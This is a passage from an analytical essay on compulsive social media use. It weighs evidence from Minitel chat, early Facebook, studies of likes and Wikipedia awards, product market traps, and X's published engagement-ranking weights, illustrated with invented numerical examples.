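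Chat was not part of the original plan, but a user in Strasbourg broke into the staff's tool for sending help messages and used it to talk to friends. Landaret's team then made chat an official feature, and within six months people were connected for a total of 700 hours a day. An earlier trial near Paris, which offered information but no chat, had totalled 100 to 300 hours. The comparison supports the community explanation, but less strongly than the totals suggest, because the trials took place in different towns and the totals do not account for the number of users.

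The later history of Minitel chat makes the evidence harder to interpret. From 1984, France's telephone company charged people for each service on their telephone bills and passed the money to the service providers, minus a percentage. This gave sex-chat services a reason to prolong conversations, and they hired people to do it. Most of the hired chatters were young men pretending to be women. An actor named Denis played four or five women at once, several nights a week, for 30 francs an hour. Henri de Maublanc, who ran a competing chat service, estimated that services with such "false persons" accounted for about a million of the 1.5 million hours a month people spent on Minitel chat by the early 1990s.

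A service without ranking can still be designed to keep people online. Minitel is good evidence that compulsive use doesn't require a ranking algorithm, but weaker evidence that ordinary conversation is enough to cause it.

Hourly charges also limited compulsive use. Rheingold reports that most of the early Minitel addicts ran out of money or credit and lost access. Ten of the people Chou interviewed in Taiwan stayed logged on for all their waking hours, all from a laboratory, workplace or dormitory, where users usually paid nothing. None of the people who connected from home stayed on all day. This matters for comparisons with the present, because people who seemed to have mild habits on a metered service, such as a BBS reached by paid phone calls in 1990, might have used it much more if it had been free.

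### Later services without a personalised feed

Facebook had no News Feed when it opened at Harvard in 2004, and most of its spread from college to college came before the feed launched in September 2006. Students used the early site largely to look at one another's profiles. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges that were still waiting for it. Mental health got worse where Facebook arrived, and more students said that poor mental health was harming their academic work.

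This is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Taiwanese survey, because students did not choose when their college would get Facebook. But it measures a different outcome. The researchers' main explanation is that Facebook encouraged students to compare themselves unfavourably with others, and a student can feel worse after ten minutes of that and still log off easily. The study shows that a social platform can do harm before it has a ranked feed, but not that the students were using it compulsively.

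Messaging apps are a closer match to the old chat rooms. WhatsApp lists conversations by the latest message, without predicting which one will hold the user's attention longest. Rozgonjuk and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Smartphone, WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram, and Snapchat*, asked people about symptoms of problematic use separately for each app, and some reported them for WhatsApp too. This fits the finding by Facebook's own researchers that problematic users sent far more messages than otherwise similar users.

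Comparing scores between apps is risky. The same person often uses all of them, and someone who is anxious about their phone may give worried answers about every app on it. The questions may also mean different things for different apps. A woman who checks WhatsApp forty times a day because her mother is in hospital could report preoccupation, and distress at being cut off, without having a problem with WhatsApp. Ignoring a message might have consequences for her that ignoring an Instagram video would not.

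Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is an intermediate case because it ranks stories by votes, age and other factors but does not tailor the front page to each reader. It has an optional setting called "noprocrast" that locks users out after a set time on the site, by default for three hours after 20 minutes of use. People would have little use for this setting if they always spent as long on the site as they intended, so it is evidence of a self-control gap even without personalized ranking.

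Chou's university eventually adopted a similar measure. It first proposed cutting the power to every dormitory room at 1 a.m., but students protested loudly online. As a compromise, it let students choose to live in dormitories where the power went off at midnight. Some may have chosen them to limit their own late nights, but others probably just wanted to sleep without a roommate typing. People's reasons for using the Hacker News setting are clearer, because it restricts only the person who turns it on. But a person can use it to prevent a minor annoyance, so its existence is weak evidence of how many users are seriously harmed.

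### How many people, and how badly

One well-documented case is enough to prove that compulsive use can occur without ranking, and the case of the student who had to kill a MUD character to pass comes very close to being sufficient by itself. Together with the other accounts, it is strong evidence against the view that people lose control only when an algorithm is choosing for them.

The number of such people is far less certain. In Egger and Rauterberg's 1996 online survey, *Internet Behavior and Addiction*, 10.6 per cent of respondents considered themselves addicted to or dependent on the internet. Only three of the 450 respondents came through an internet addiction support group, so the figure is less distorted than Young's. But the respondents were still volunteers, and 84 per cent were men. In 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *Almost 6% of Internet Users Are Addicts, Study Finds* reported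 a lower estimate, based on users of a single website. That study's categories of addiction included gambling, stock trading and shopping, so even an accurate estimate of internet addiction would overstate compulsive use of online communities.

Young told Belluck that between 2 and 5 per cent of America's 20 million internet users might be addicted, which would be 400,000 to a million people. She took those percentages from rates of alcoholism, not from her survey. In 1997 she said she was not claiming the problem was widespread.

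Few people sought treatment. The computer addiction clinic at McLean Hospital, near Boston, got about two visits a week in 1996, mostly from worried friends and relatives. Jonathan Kandell, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, spent a year trying to find enough people for a support group, and similar groups at two other universities failed because they also found too few people. Severe cases may have been rare, but a fair number of people could have been in trouble without seeking treatment. More than 90 per cent of the heavy users Chou interviewed had never thought of seeking help, and several found the idea of seeing a counsellor about the internet absurd.

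None of these studies took a random sample of online community users and counted those who had both failed to cut down and suffered serious harm. It is therefore impossible to tell whether 0.5 or 5 per cent of bulletin board users were compulsive, or whether their problems were typically as severe as those of compulsive users today. A tenfold difference in the rate before ranking algorithms would greatly change how much of today's compulsive use could be attributed to them.

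## Replies, likes and other people as a reward

The Taiwanese students who stayed up all night on bulletin boards had no ranked feed, but other people read their posts. Psychologists call other people's approval or attention, such as a like or a reply, a social reward. Such rewards could keep people coming back through the same kind of learning that gets a rat to press a lever for food.

### From one reply to the next visit

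Suppose a woman posts a photo of her roses on a gardening forum. Her photos usually get about 5 likes, so she expects 5, but this one gets 12. The difference of 7 is a prediction error, and according to learning theory she uses it to adjust her expectations. If she moves a fifth of the way towards the new result, she will expect 6.4 likes next time. Posting seems slightly more worthwhile than before, so she posts again a little sooner. If her next photo gets only 2 likes, her expectation falls to about 5.5, and she waits longer before posting again.

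She also has to go back to the forum to find out how people responded to each photo. One post can lead to ten visits, most of which turn up nothing new, and on any visit she may start reading something else.

In *Social media as a modern-day Skinner Box?*, the psychologist Björn Lindström recalls being disappointed when his occasional Instagram photos got fewer likes than he expected, and exhilarated when the likes kept coming. He looked for research on whether reward learning explains how people use social platforms, and found that hardly anyone had tested the idea.

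This kind of learning isn't a problem in itself, and the woman may simply be glad that people like her roses. It would contribute to compulsive use if the prospect of likes kept drawing her back after she had decided to stop, and she lost sleep as a result.

### Slot machines and Skinner boxes

In a Skinner box, an animal gets food by pressing a lever. If the experimenter uses a variable-ratio schedule, in which food arrives after an unpredictable number of presses, the animal presses quickly and keeps going long after the food stops. Slot machines pay out in much the same way. Gunschera and colleagues list likes, comments and notifications on variable-ratio schedules among the features that people suspect of making TikTok addictive.

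The comparison makes it plausible that people would put up with many fruitless visits for an occasional good one, but it fits posting better than checking. A gambler who pulls the lever twice as often will win about twice as many jackpots, and someone who posts twice as often may get more likes. Checking twice as often does not produce more replies, because they arrive whenever other people write them. Checking is closer to a variable-interval schedule, in which a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and the animal gets it the next time it presses the lever. Animals on interval schedules respond steadily, but usually more slowly than on ratio schedules.

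Letters and forum replies both arrive regardless of how often people check for them. Few people check their letterbox many times a day, because the post comes only once. Replies on a busy forum can come at any minute, so another check could always turn up a new one.

Even if social platforms rewarded people exactly as slot machines do, that wouldn't show that people lose control. Fishing also rewards people unpredictably, and most anglers can stop when they want to. To find out whether unpredictability matters on social platforms, researchers would need to hold the average number of likes constant and vary only the spread, which the best-known experiment on likes did not do. For example, they could give some people exactly 10 likes per post and others anything from 0 to 20.

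### Lindström's model of posting

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed about a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. Animals in a Skinner box press faster when food is more plentiful, because they then miss more food each time they pause. The team tested whether people time their posts in the same way.

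In their model, a person who posts after a gap of τ (the Greek letter tau) receives a reward R, measured in likes, but also bears two costs. The effort cost is C/τ, where C is how much effort posting takes for that person. It is higher for short gaps because posting three times in one day is more of a strain than posting three times in three days. The cost of waiting is R̄ × τ, where R̄ is the average reward rate, meaning the net reward the person has come to expect over time. Someone who usually gets a lot of likes gives up more by staying silent for a week. The prediction error, δ, is what remains after subtracting both costs:

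δ = R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

This table shows the two costs for a person whose effort cost C is 4, with invented numbers.

| Days between posts | Effort cost | Waiting cost if R̄ is 1 | Total cost if R̄ is 1 | Waiting cost if R̄ is 4 | Total cost if R̄ is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 |

The gap between posts with the lowest total cost is two days when the reward rate is 1 and one day when it is 4. In general, the best gap is the square root of C/R̄, so posting twice as often makes sense only when a person expects four times the reward.

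In the model, people find a good gap between posts by trial and error rather than by calculation. Someone who waited longer than last time tends to wait longer again if the result was good, and less if it was disappointing. After each post, the person also adds a fraction of δ to the expected reward rate. This fraction, the learning rate, differs from person to person.

### What the posts and the experiment showed

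For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than a simpler one in which people post at a steady average rate and ignore likes. When a user's reward rate was high for that user, the gaps between posts were about 18 per cent shorter, or roughly eight hours. The gaps were 8 per cent shorter on a men's fashion forum, 16 per cent on a women's fashion forum and 18 per cent on a gardening forum.

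A 1 per cent rise in the reward rate was associated with gaps between posts that were 0.34 per cent shorter on Instagram and 0.18 to 0.41 per cent shorter on the forums. The square-root rule predicts about 0.5 per cent, so people seem to respond to likes somewhat less than a perfect reward-seeker would. Some hardly respond at all; in one of the four groups into which Lindström and colleagues sorted users, the model that ignored likes fit behaviour far better. Instagram users with many followers also seemed to get less out of each like.

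The 18 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's reward rate depends partly on the lengths of earlier gaps between posts. People tend to post in bursts, so the reward rate and the next gap could be linked even if likes had no effect. A separate test found that past likes helped to predict the next gap after taking earlier gaps into account, but it can't rule out a common cause. For example, a holiday could lead someone to take better photos, get more likes and post more often.

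The team therefore ran an experiment with 176 people, who could post memes as often as they wanted during a 25-minute online session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled the numbers. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. People waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

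This experiment shows that likes can cause people to post sooner, though the effect is modest. The average post got 4.5 likes in one half and 14.5 in the other, and this more than threefold difference changed the timing of posts by about a tenth. The experiment also provides little evidence about the comparison with slot machines, because both ranges of likes were equally wide, so the average reward changed while its unpredictability stayed about the same.

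### Likes before the ranked feed

The Instagram posts come from a dataset that Ferrara, Interdonato and Tagarelli (2014) collected for *Online Popularity and Topical Interests through the Lens of Instagram* between 20 January and 17 February 2014, when Instagram's feed was still chronological. Owen (2016) reported on 7 June 2016 that the ranked feed had reached all users. Likes were therefore linked to posting frequency more than two years before Instagram ranked everyone's feed, and the pattern also held on three traditional discussion forums. This is good evidence that social reward can work without engagement ranking.

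The study by Lindström and colleagues can't show whether ranking makes the effect stronger. Comparing Instagram in 2014 with Instagram today might help, but they had only the 2014 data.

The Instagram users were also unusual. Ferrara and colleagues picked people who had entered Instagram's weekend photo contests, and the posts in their dataset averaged about 740 likes. Lindström and colleagues found no sign that entering contests was related to how people posted. But a teenager whose photos get eight likes from school friends might respond differently, and could plausibly care more about each like.

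The study's main limitation for explaining compulsive use is that it measured only posting. A person who posts every 36 hours instead of every 44 has not lost control. The data do not record scrolling, checking for likes, or wanting to stop, and many people who spend hours a day on a platform rarely post. Lindström and colleagues say that their data do not directly show whether intense use is harmful or addictive.

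### Later studies of likes and habit

Studies of Twitter suggest that likes matter less for some people than the Instagram results imply. In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether people posted more on the day after their posts did well. They found a stronger response to likes among people with symptoms of depression. The study covered 7,736 users and more than 17 million posts across three datasets.

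In the first dataset, more likes than usual predicted slightly more posts the next day. A day that was one standard deviation better for likes predicted only 0.03 standard deviations more posting, which accounts for far less than 1 per cent of the day-to-day variation. In the second, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero after the researchers allowed for how much people had posted the day before. In the third, people on average posted slightly less after a day with many likes. Mirea and colleagues suspect that this was because likes did less to encourage people who got few of them.

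In the third dataset, participants also answered questions about other psychiatric symptoms. A group of symptoms that included obsessive-compulsive behaviour, alcohol addiction and eating disorders was associated with persistence, the tendency to post a lot the day after posting a lot, but was not clearly related to the response to likes. The association with persistence disappeared when the researchers added further controls, so it is tentative. If it is real, the people most prone to compulsive behaviour may not be those who respond most strongly to likes.

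*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, from the University of Cambridge, models the posting of 2,696 Twitter users as a mixture of reward learning and habit. The reward-learning part adjusts to the likes a person gets, while the habitual part repeats what the person has done before. Turner (2024) describes the model as building on Lindström's. The mixture held up in a preregistered replication.

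People who posted more often showed more signs of habit. Younger people and women changed their behavior more in response to likes, while older people and men were more habitual. Because a habit may outlast whatever started it, studies of established users could underestimate how much likes contributed to their use.

Other people's posts may matter as well as their approval. Sero and Lindström (2026), in *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour*, modelled 3.3 million posts by 500 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. They found that stable habits, likes and the posts users saw in their networks all influenced posting, and that none explained it alone.

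### Randomised awards on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a useful place to test the effect of social rewards because its editors work as a community and get no payment or ranked feed of friends' posts. Editors can thank one another with a "barnstar", an award that costs nothing to give. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to a random subset of the most productive 1 per cent of editors. The awards raised recipients' productivity by 60 per cent compared with a control group and made them about six times as likely to get further barnstars from other editors.

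This effect is much larger than any in the studies of likes. A barnstar is rarer than a like and shows that somebody noticed months of work, so it may be more rewarding. The second result suggests how social reward can build on itself, with one award leading to more work, more visibility and more awards.

The effect doesn't seem to apply to everyone. In a later experiment, researchers gave awards to Wikipedia editors whose activity levels varied widely. Only those who were already highly productive did more work, and the less active editors who received awards were less likely to stay. Social reward may therefore do more to intensify heavy use than to turn casual users into heavy ones.

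Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?* describes another experiment with symbolic awards. The researcher, Gallus, thinks the award worked mainly because editors identified with a community, since receiving it made them feel part of an exclusive group. If Gallus is right, an automated badge from a stranger's website would have much less effect, even if it looked the same.

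Because the awards were given at random, these experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than the Twitter data. They show that recognition from other people can sharply increase use, but an editor who does 60 per cent more work on an encyclopedia may be glad to have done it. The experiments were not designed to measure whether editors wanted to cut down, so they don't show how much of the increase was unwanted.

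### When people want everyone to leave

Other people can keep someone on a platform without rewarding them, if leaving means missing what everyone else is talking about. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this among American college students in 2023. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the platform under different conditions.

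To encourage honest answers, the researchers told students that a computer would generate an offer, and that a student who had accepted less could be chosen to deactivate their account and receive the full offer. Students who asked for more than the platform was worth to them could therefore miss a deal they would have liked. In the last condition, one randomly chosen student would decide for every participating student at the university, and the others would get just enough money to make up for their loss.

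| Average value of four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| I leave, and the researchers ask other participating students to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average student on TikTok would have to be paid $55 to quit alone, but would pay $24 for all participating students at their university to quit, themselves included. These figures imply that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse for them than having all participants quit. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product that they would prefer nobody had.

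The averages overstate how widespread the trap is, at least for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users preferred that everyone leave, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users did, and the median Instagram user would have needed $10 to accept it. The order reversed when the researchers asked a simpler question, whether people would rather live in a world without the platform. Fifty-seven per cent of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33 per cent of TikTok users. Some TikTok users apparently preferred a shared four-week break to losing the app for good.

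The students were also self-selected. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users the researchers approached were willing to take part, and people who can't imagine giving up a platform are probably less likely to volunteer. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent would still have preferred a world without it. The mass deactivation never took place because it depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, which the researchers never managed to do. On average, students in the Instagram study had put the chance of this happening at 45 per cent, so they had some reason to take the question seriously.

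Students in a parallel experiment put a positive value on map apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them, and *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent would prefer a world without them. So the results for TikTok and Instagram probably don't come from a general dislike of phones or an odd feature of the questions.

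### A trap without a loss of control

A person with perfect self-control can still be in this trap. Suppose a student thinks Instagram is a waste of time, but her friends arrange everything there. If she could decide in advance how much to use it next month, with her friends still on it, she might choose the same amount as now. In that case she has no self-control gap, and a timer that locked her out would make her worse off.

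In a survey, though, she could look like a compulsive user. She would say that she wants to stop, and that she tried last spring but went back after a week because she was missing too much. If Instagram also cuts into her sleep, she meets the definition of compulsive use. Her problem would go away if her friends moved to another platform, much as the student in Taiwan felt no anxiety during an outage that also cut off friends.

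Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Each answer could fall into more than one category. Among the Instagram users, 76 per cent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 per cent mentioned addiction or poor self-control. Among the TikTok users, the figures were 40 and 33 per cent.

This difference is roughly what one would expect if both explanations of compulsive use were partly right. Instagram relies more on people's existing social networks, and its users mostly described being stuck because of other people. TikTok's algorithm readily promotes videos by strangers, and its users were three times as likely as Instagram users to describe a loss of control. But these are short written answers from 131 Instagram users and 121 TikTok users, and the platforms differ in many other ways. TikTok's reputation for being addictive might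 also have influenced how its users described it.

The middle row of the table fits the community explanation less well. Asking other students to leave reduced the platform's value by only 29 per cent for TikTok and 21 per cent for Instagram, when it should have removed most of that value if those students were the main attraction. Part of the reason is that many friends would have remained, since students estimated that only 60 per cent of their mutual friends on Instagram were at college with them. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students might also enjoy being among the few with access. A simpler possibility is that much of what people value, especially on TikTok, comes from strangers.

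### Who sees a post

Ranking can change how much social reward people get even if the community stays the same, because nobody can like a post they never see. A chronological feed also hides many posts under newer ones. According to Instagram, by 2016 people were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. The ranked feed changed which posts they missed because, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card* (2022), it favours those that people are likely to find interesting or interact with.

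Suppose a man with 200 followers posts a photo of his dog and a photo of a hike. One in five people who see the dog photo would like it, but only one in twenty would like the hike photo. A chronological feed would show each photo to 60 followers, and a ranked feed would show the dog photo to more people.

| Invented example | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 60 views, 12 likes | 100 views, 20 likes |
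| Hiking photo | 60 views, 3 likes | 20 views, 1 like |
| Total | 120 views, 15 likes | 120 views, 21 likes |

The same followers with the same tastes now give him 40 per cent more likes. His rewards also vary more, from 1 to 20 instead of 3 to 12. If Lindström's model is right, the higher average will lead him to post sooner, and if the slot-machine comparison is right, the wider spread may keep him checking.

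His followers have limited time, so if they see more of his dog, they see less of other users' posts, perhaps including those of a friend whose photos rarely get many likes. That friend may then post less or stop. Ranking could therefore strengthen the pull of social reward for some people and weaken it for others, and on average it could do either. Instagram knows that people who post care about this. Mosseri (2023) wrote *Instagram Ranking Explained* partly to help creators understand how their posts might reach people.

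An experiment that switched only the man's feed to chronological order would miss this effect, because his followers' feeds would still be ranked and his dog would get as many likes as before.

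## How ranking for engagement works and why it may prolong unwanted use

A platform with a ranked feed picks a small batch of posts for each user out of millions, and picks again whenever the user opens the app or scrolls far enough. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that does this for its "For You" feed. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the August 2026 release includes the central code that finds and orders posts for each user (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*).

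### One request for a feed

Suppose a woman opens X in bed at 11 p.m. According to the description X (2026) released with its code in May, the system first looks up her recent activity and the accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search of everyone else's posts. For the search, a model converts her history and each post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. This can bring her a stranger's post that nobody she knows has shared.

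The system removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. For each remaining post, a second model estimates the probability that she will take each of about fifteen actions. These include liking the post, replying, reposting it, lingering on it and following its author, but also marking it "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting it. X has removed all its hand-designed measures of relevance, so these estimates come from patterns in what she and other people have done before.

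The system then multiplies each probability by a weight that X has chosen for that action, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

X gives positive weights to actions it counts as good and negative weights to blocking and reporting. After some adjustments, such as marking down an author who appears repeatedly, the system sorts the posts by score, makes a last check for spam and violent content, and shows her the top of the list.

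Her response immediately becomes part of the history that the model uses for her next request. Platforms also periodically retrain their models on everyone's logged responses, so what she does tonight can slightly change what other people see next week.

### Three posts and their scores

On 13 August 2026, X published the working weights of its ranking system. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link to share it elsewhere, and −234 for a report. The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

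This table applies some of those weights to three posts. The probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copied link (20) | Report (−234) | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's insult to her political party | 4% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Stranger's recipe | 10% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

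The insult ranks first, although she is more than seven times as likely to like her friend's photo. Most of the insult's score comes from the 10 per cent chance that she will argue with it. A chronological feed would show her only the photo, because she doesn't follow either stranger.

The negative weights are so large that the insult would fall from first place to last if her chance of reporting it rose from 0.02 to 0.13 per cent. When X published the weights, some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of likes and reports. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a large weight to have any effect.

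The weights also change over time. In 2023, Twitter's published documents suggested that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered counted as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. A reply now counts as much as five reposts. Both formulas promote posts that start conversations, so X's ranking strengthens one of the attractions that cause compulsive use according to the community explanation.

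None of the fifteen actions indicates that a user wished, the next morning, that she had gone to sleep. She could press "not interested", but that applies to only one post, and she may have enjoyed every post and still regretted the hour she spent. The formula also scores each post separately and doesn't account for how long she has already been scrolling.

It is hard to tell from the code how many minutes ranking adds to a user's evening. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes this point about a feature that multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Their reach may have grown by a larger or smaller factor, because a score affects reach only through repeated rounds of users responding and the system adjusting. Only Twitter could measure the actual effect, by running an experiment.

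### When the impulsive self does the clicking

A formula like X's can do harm because people also click on things they are not glad to have seen. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, users often click on impulse, which can lead to long sessions that benefit them very little. The model also shows that some changes to a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

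A simplified version with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A man opens a video app in bed, planning to watch ten videos, each worth one point to him. For every video he watches after the tenth, he loses one point in missed sleep. He still watches each one that appeals to his impulsive self, and stops at the first that doesn't. If each new video appeals with probability p, he watches p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average.

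| Chance that the next video appeals | Unwanted videos | Total videos | Net benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 29 | −9 |

As the recommender gets better, small improvements in prediction add more unwanted videos. Going from 50 to 80 per cent adds three, but going from 90 to 95 adds ten. At 90 per cent he has a long session and gets almost nothing out of it. At 95 per cent he would be better off never opening the app, and if his forward-looking self realises this, he will delete it. The company would see his viewing climb from 11 videos to 14 to 19 and then drop to zero.

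Higher engagement can also be good for him. Suppose the chance of an appealing video stays at 80 per cent, but the company finds five more videos a night that he is glad to have watched. His total again rises from 14 to 19, but his net benefit rises from 6 points to 11. A company that counts only videos can't distinguish this change from the earlier one that left him with a single point. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the kinds of content available and on how the company changes the mix.

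The example explains unwanted use better than compulsive use, because a man who deletes the app as soon as it makes him worse off has not lost control of his use. When people try to quit and fail, something must keep bringing them back, which could be a habit or other people. Suppose the man's friends send him messages on the app that are worth 10 points a night. With a feed that appeals to him 95 per cent of the time, he is now one point better off opening the app, so he keeps it and watches 19 unwanted videos a night. He would have deleted the app if his friends weren't on it, and he would watch only one unwanted video a night if they were but the feed appealed to him half the time. In this version, ranking and community together cause far more unwanted use than the sum of their separate effects, even though his friends appear in none of the videos.

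### What people say they prefer

If much clicking is impulsive, people should often say they would prefer something other than what a ranked feed shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets Twitter's ranking selected for users with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

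The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. One would expect this if political posts were typically like the invented insult above, which people argue with but would rather not have seen.

The finding about preferences is specific to politics, where anger produces a lot of replies. A person who uses Twitter for football or knitting may be happy with what the ranking selects. Preferring different tweets also doesn't mean wanting to stop, since someone might like a calmer feed better and read it for just as long, or longer.

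Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. The feed would contain less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it might also show people more of what they already agree with. Stated preferences have their own biases. For example, people may say they want balanced news because it sounds respectable. But stated preferences are still probably a better guide than clicks to what people want when they think ahead.

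Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a later study of 715 randomly selected X users. Researchers surveyed each user's values on a standard list of 19, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in the user's "Following" and "For You" feeds against them. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with, which X wrongly treats as interest.

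That explanation is plausible, but the mismatch could arise partly because people choose whom to follow, and presumably choose accounts that share their values. Adding strangers' posts at random would also make the feed match their values less well.

Platforms can rank feeds by something other than engagement. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), researchers ran experiments with 141 and 250 participants in which people set how much weight their feed gave to different values. Participants could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted, and these differed substantially from the feeds that engagement ranking produced. This suggests that engagement ranking was not already giving people what they valued. However, even a feed that matches someone's values perfectly can still keep them using it longer than they want.

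### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Ranked feeds used to consist mostly of posts by people the user knew. Meta's Reels are short videos that an algorithm recommends from people the user doesn't follow. In November 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that Meta did not have a monopoly in social networking. The ruling contains Meta's own figures on how Americans use its apps.

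| United States, January 2025 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down by almost a quarter | Down by more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels over two years | More than doubled | More than tripled |

On TikTok, which never depended as much on friends, people spend more than 70 per cent of their time in the recommended feed.

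These figures are a problem for a simple version of the community explanation. If people spend 7 per cent of their Instagram time on friends' posts, those posts cannot directly account for most of the unwanted time.

But people may open the app for reasons other than the content they spend most of their time on. A teenager might open Instagram to answer a friend's message and then watch Reels for forty minutes. By the measure in the table, almost none of that session involves friends, although the teenager would not have opened the app without the message. People now share mostly in private messages, often by sending one another recommended videos. Strangers can also form a community in the comments.

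The shift had other causes besides ranking. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, people moved their conversations to group chats, mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and users' old friend lists filled up with people they no longer cared about. TikTok's success then pushed Meta to copy it. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the ranking algorithm was unlikely to explain the falling share of friends' posts, because people were posting less and the company was running out of friends' posts to show.

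Earlier ranking may still have contributed to the shortage that Instagram found, if ranked feeds made people whose photos got few likes less willing to post. I know of no measurement of how large that effect was, and group chats could plausibly have caused most of the decline.

### More time as a sign of a better service

Meta gives a much more favourable account of ranking. Its *Ranking and content* describes Facebook's goal as showing people posts that they find valuable, whether or not they know the person who posted them. On this view, people spend longer on a ranked feed because they find more there that they value. Somebody with an unusual interest, such as repairing accordions, may have no friends who share it, but a recommender can find the few people who post about it.

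The FTC had argued that Meta made its apps worse by showing people too little from their friends, and cited surveys in which users asked for more. The court was unpersuaded because users' behaviour did not match their survey answers. Facebook showed some people 20 per cent more content from friends and others 20 per cent less, and the time either group spent hardly changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, people who had them spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app than a control group who did not. The judge concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

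The judge was deciding whether Meta had a monopoly, so it made sense to look at where people spend their time. Using that as evidence about unwanted use assumes that people want whatever they spend time on, which Kleinberg and colleagues question. A guest may keep eating potato chips because the host keeps refilling the bowl, even if the guest would rather stop.

The Reels experiment provides mixed evidence. People with Reels opened Instagram a little over 10 per cent more often, but their visits were about a third longer on average, so longer visits accounted for most of the extra time. The example of the man in bed would lead us to expect longer visits, but so would good videos. People with Reels were also about 5 per cent less likely to stop using Instagram. This is some evidence in Meta's favour, since people who felt that Reels were wasting their evenings would have had a reason to leave,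 but it is weaker evidence if the people who most wanted to leave were the ones who couldn't. The experiment also did not isolate the effect of ranking, because Reels added new videos and a new way of watching them along with the recommendations.

Other evidence from the court case shows that people spend more time on a service when it gets better. Facebook shows no ads to a small group of users, who spend 7 per cent more time on it. Few people would call removing ads an attempt to make users lose control. Time spent is therefore a real but ambiguous signal of quality, and a company that ignored it would probably build a worse product.

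### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, generally under 30 seconds long, reminding viewers that it was late. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent.

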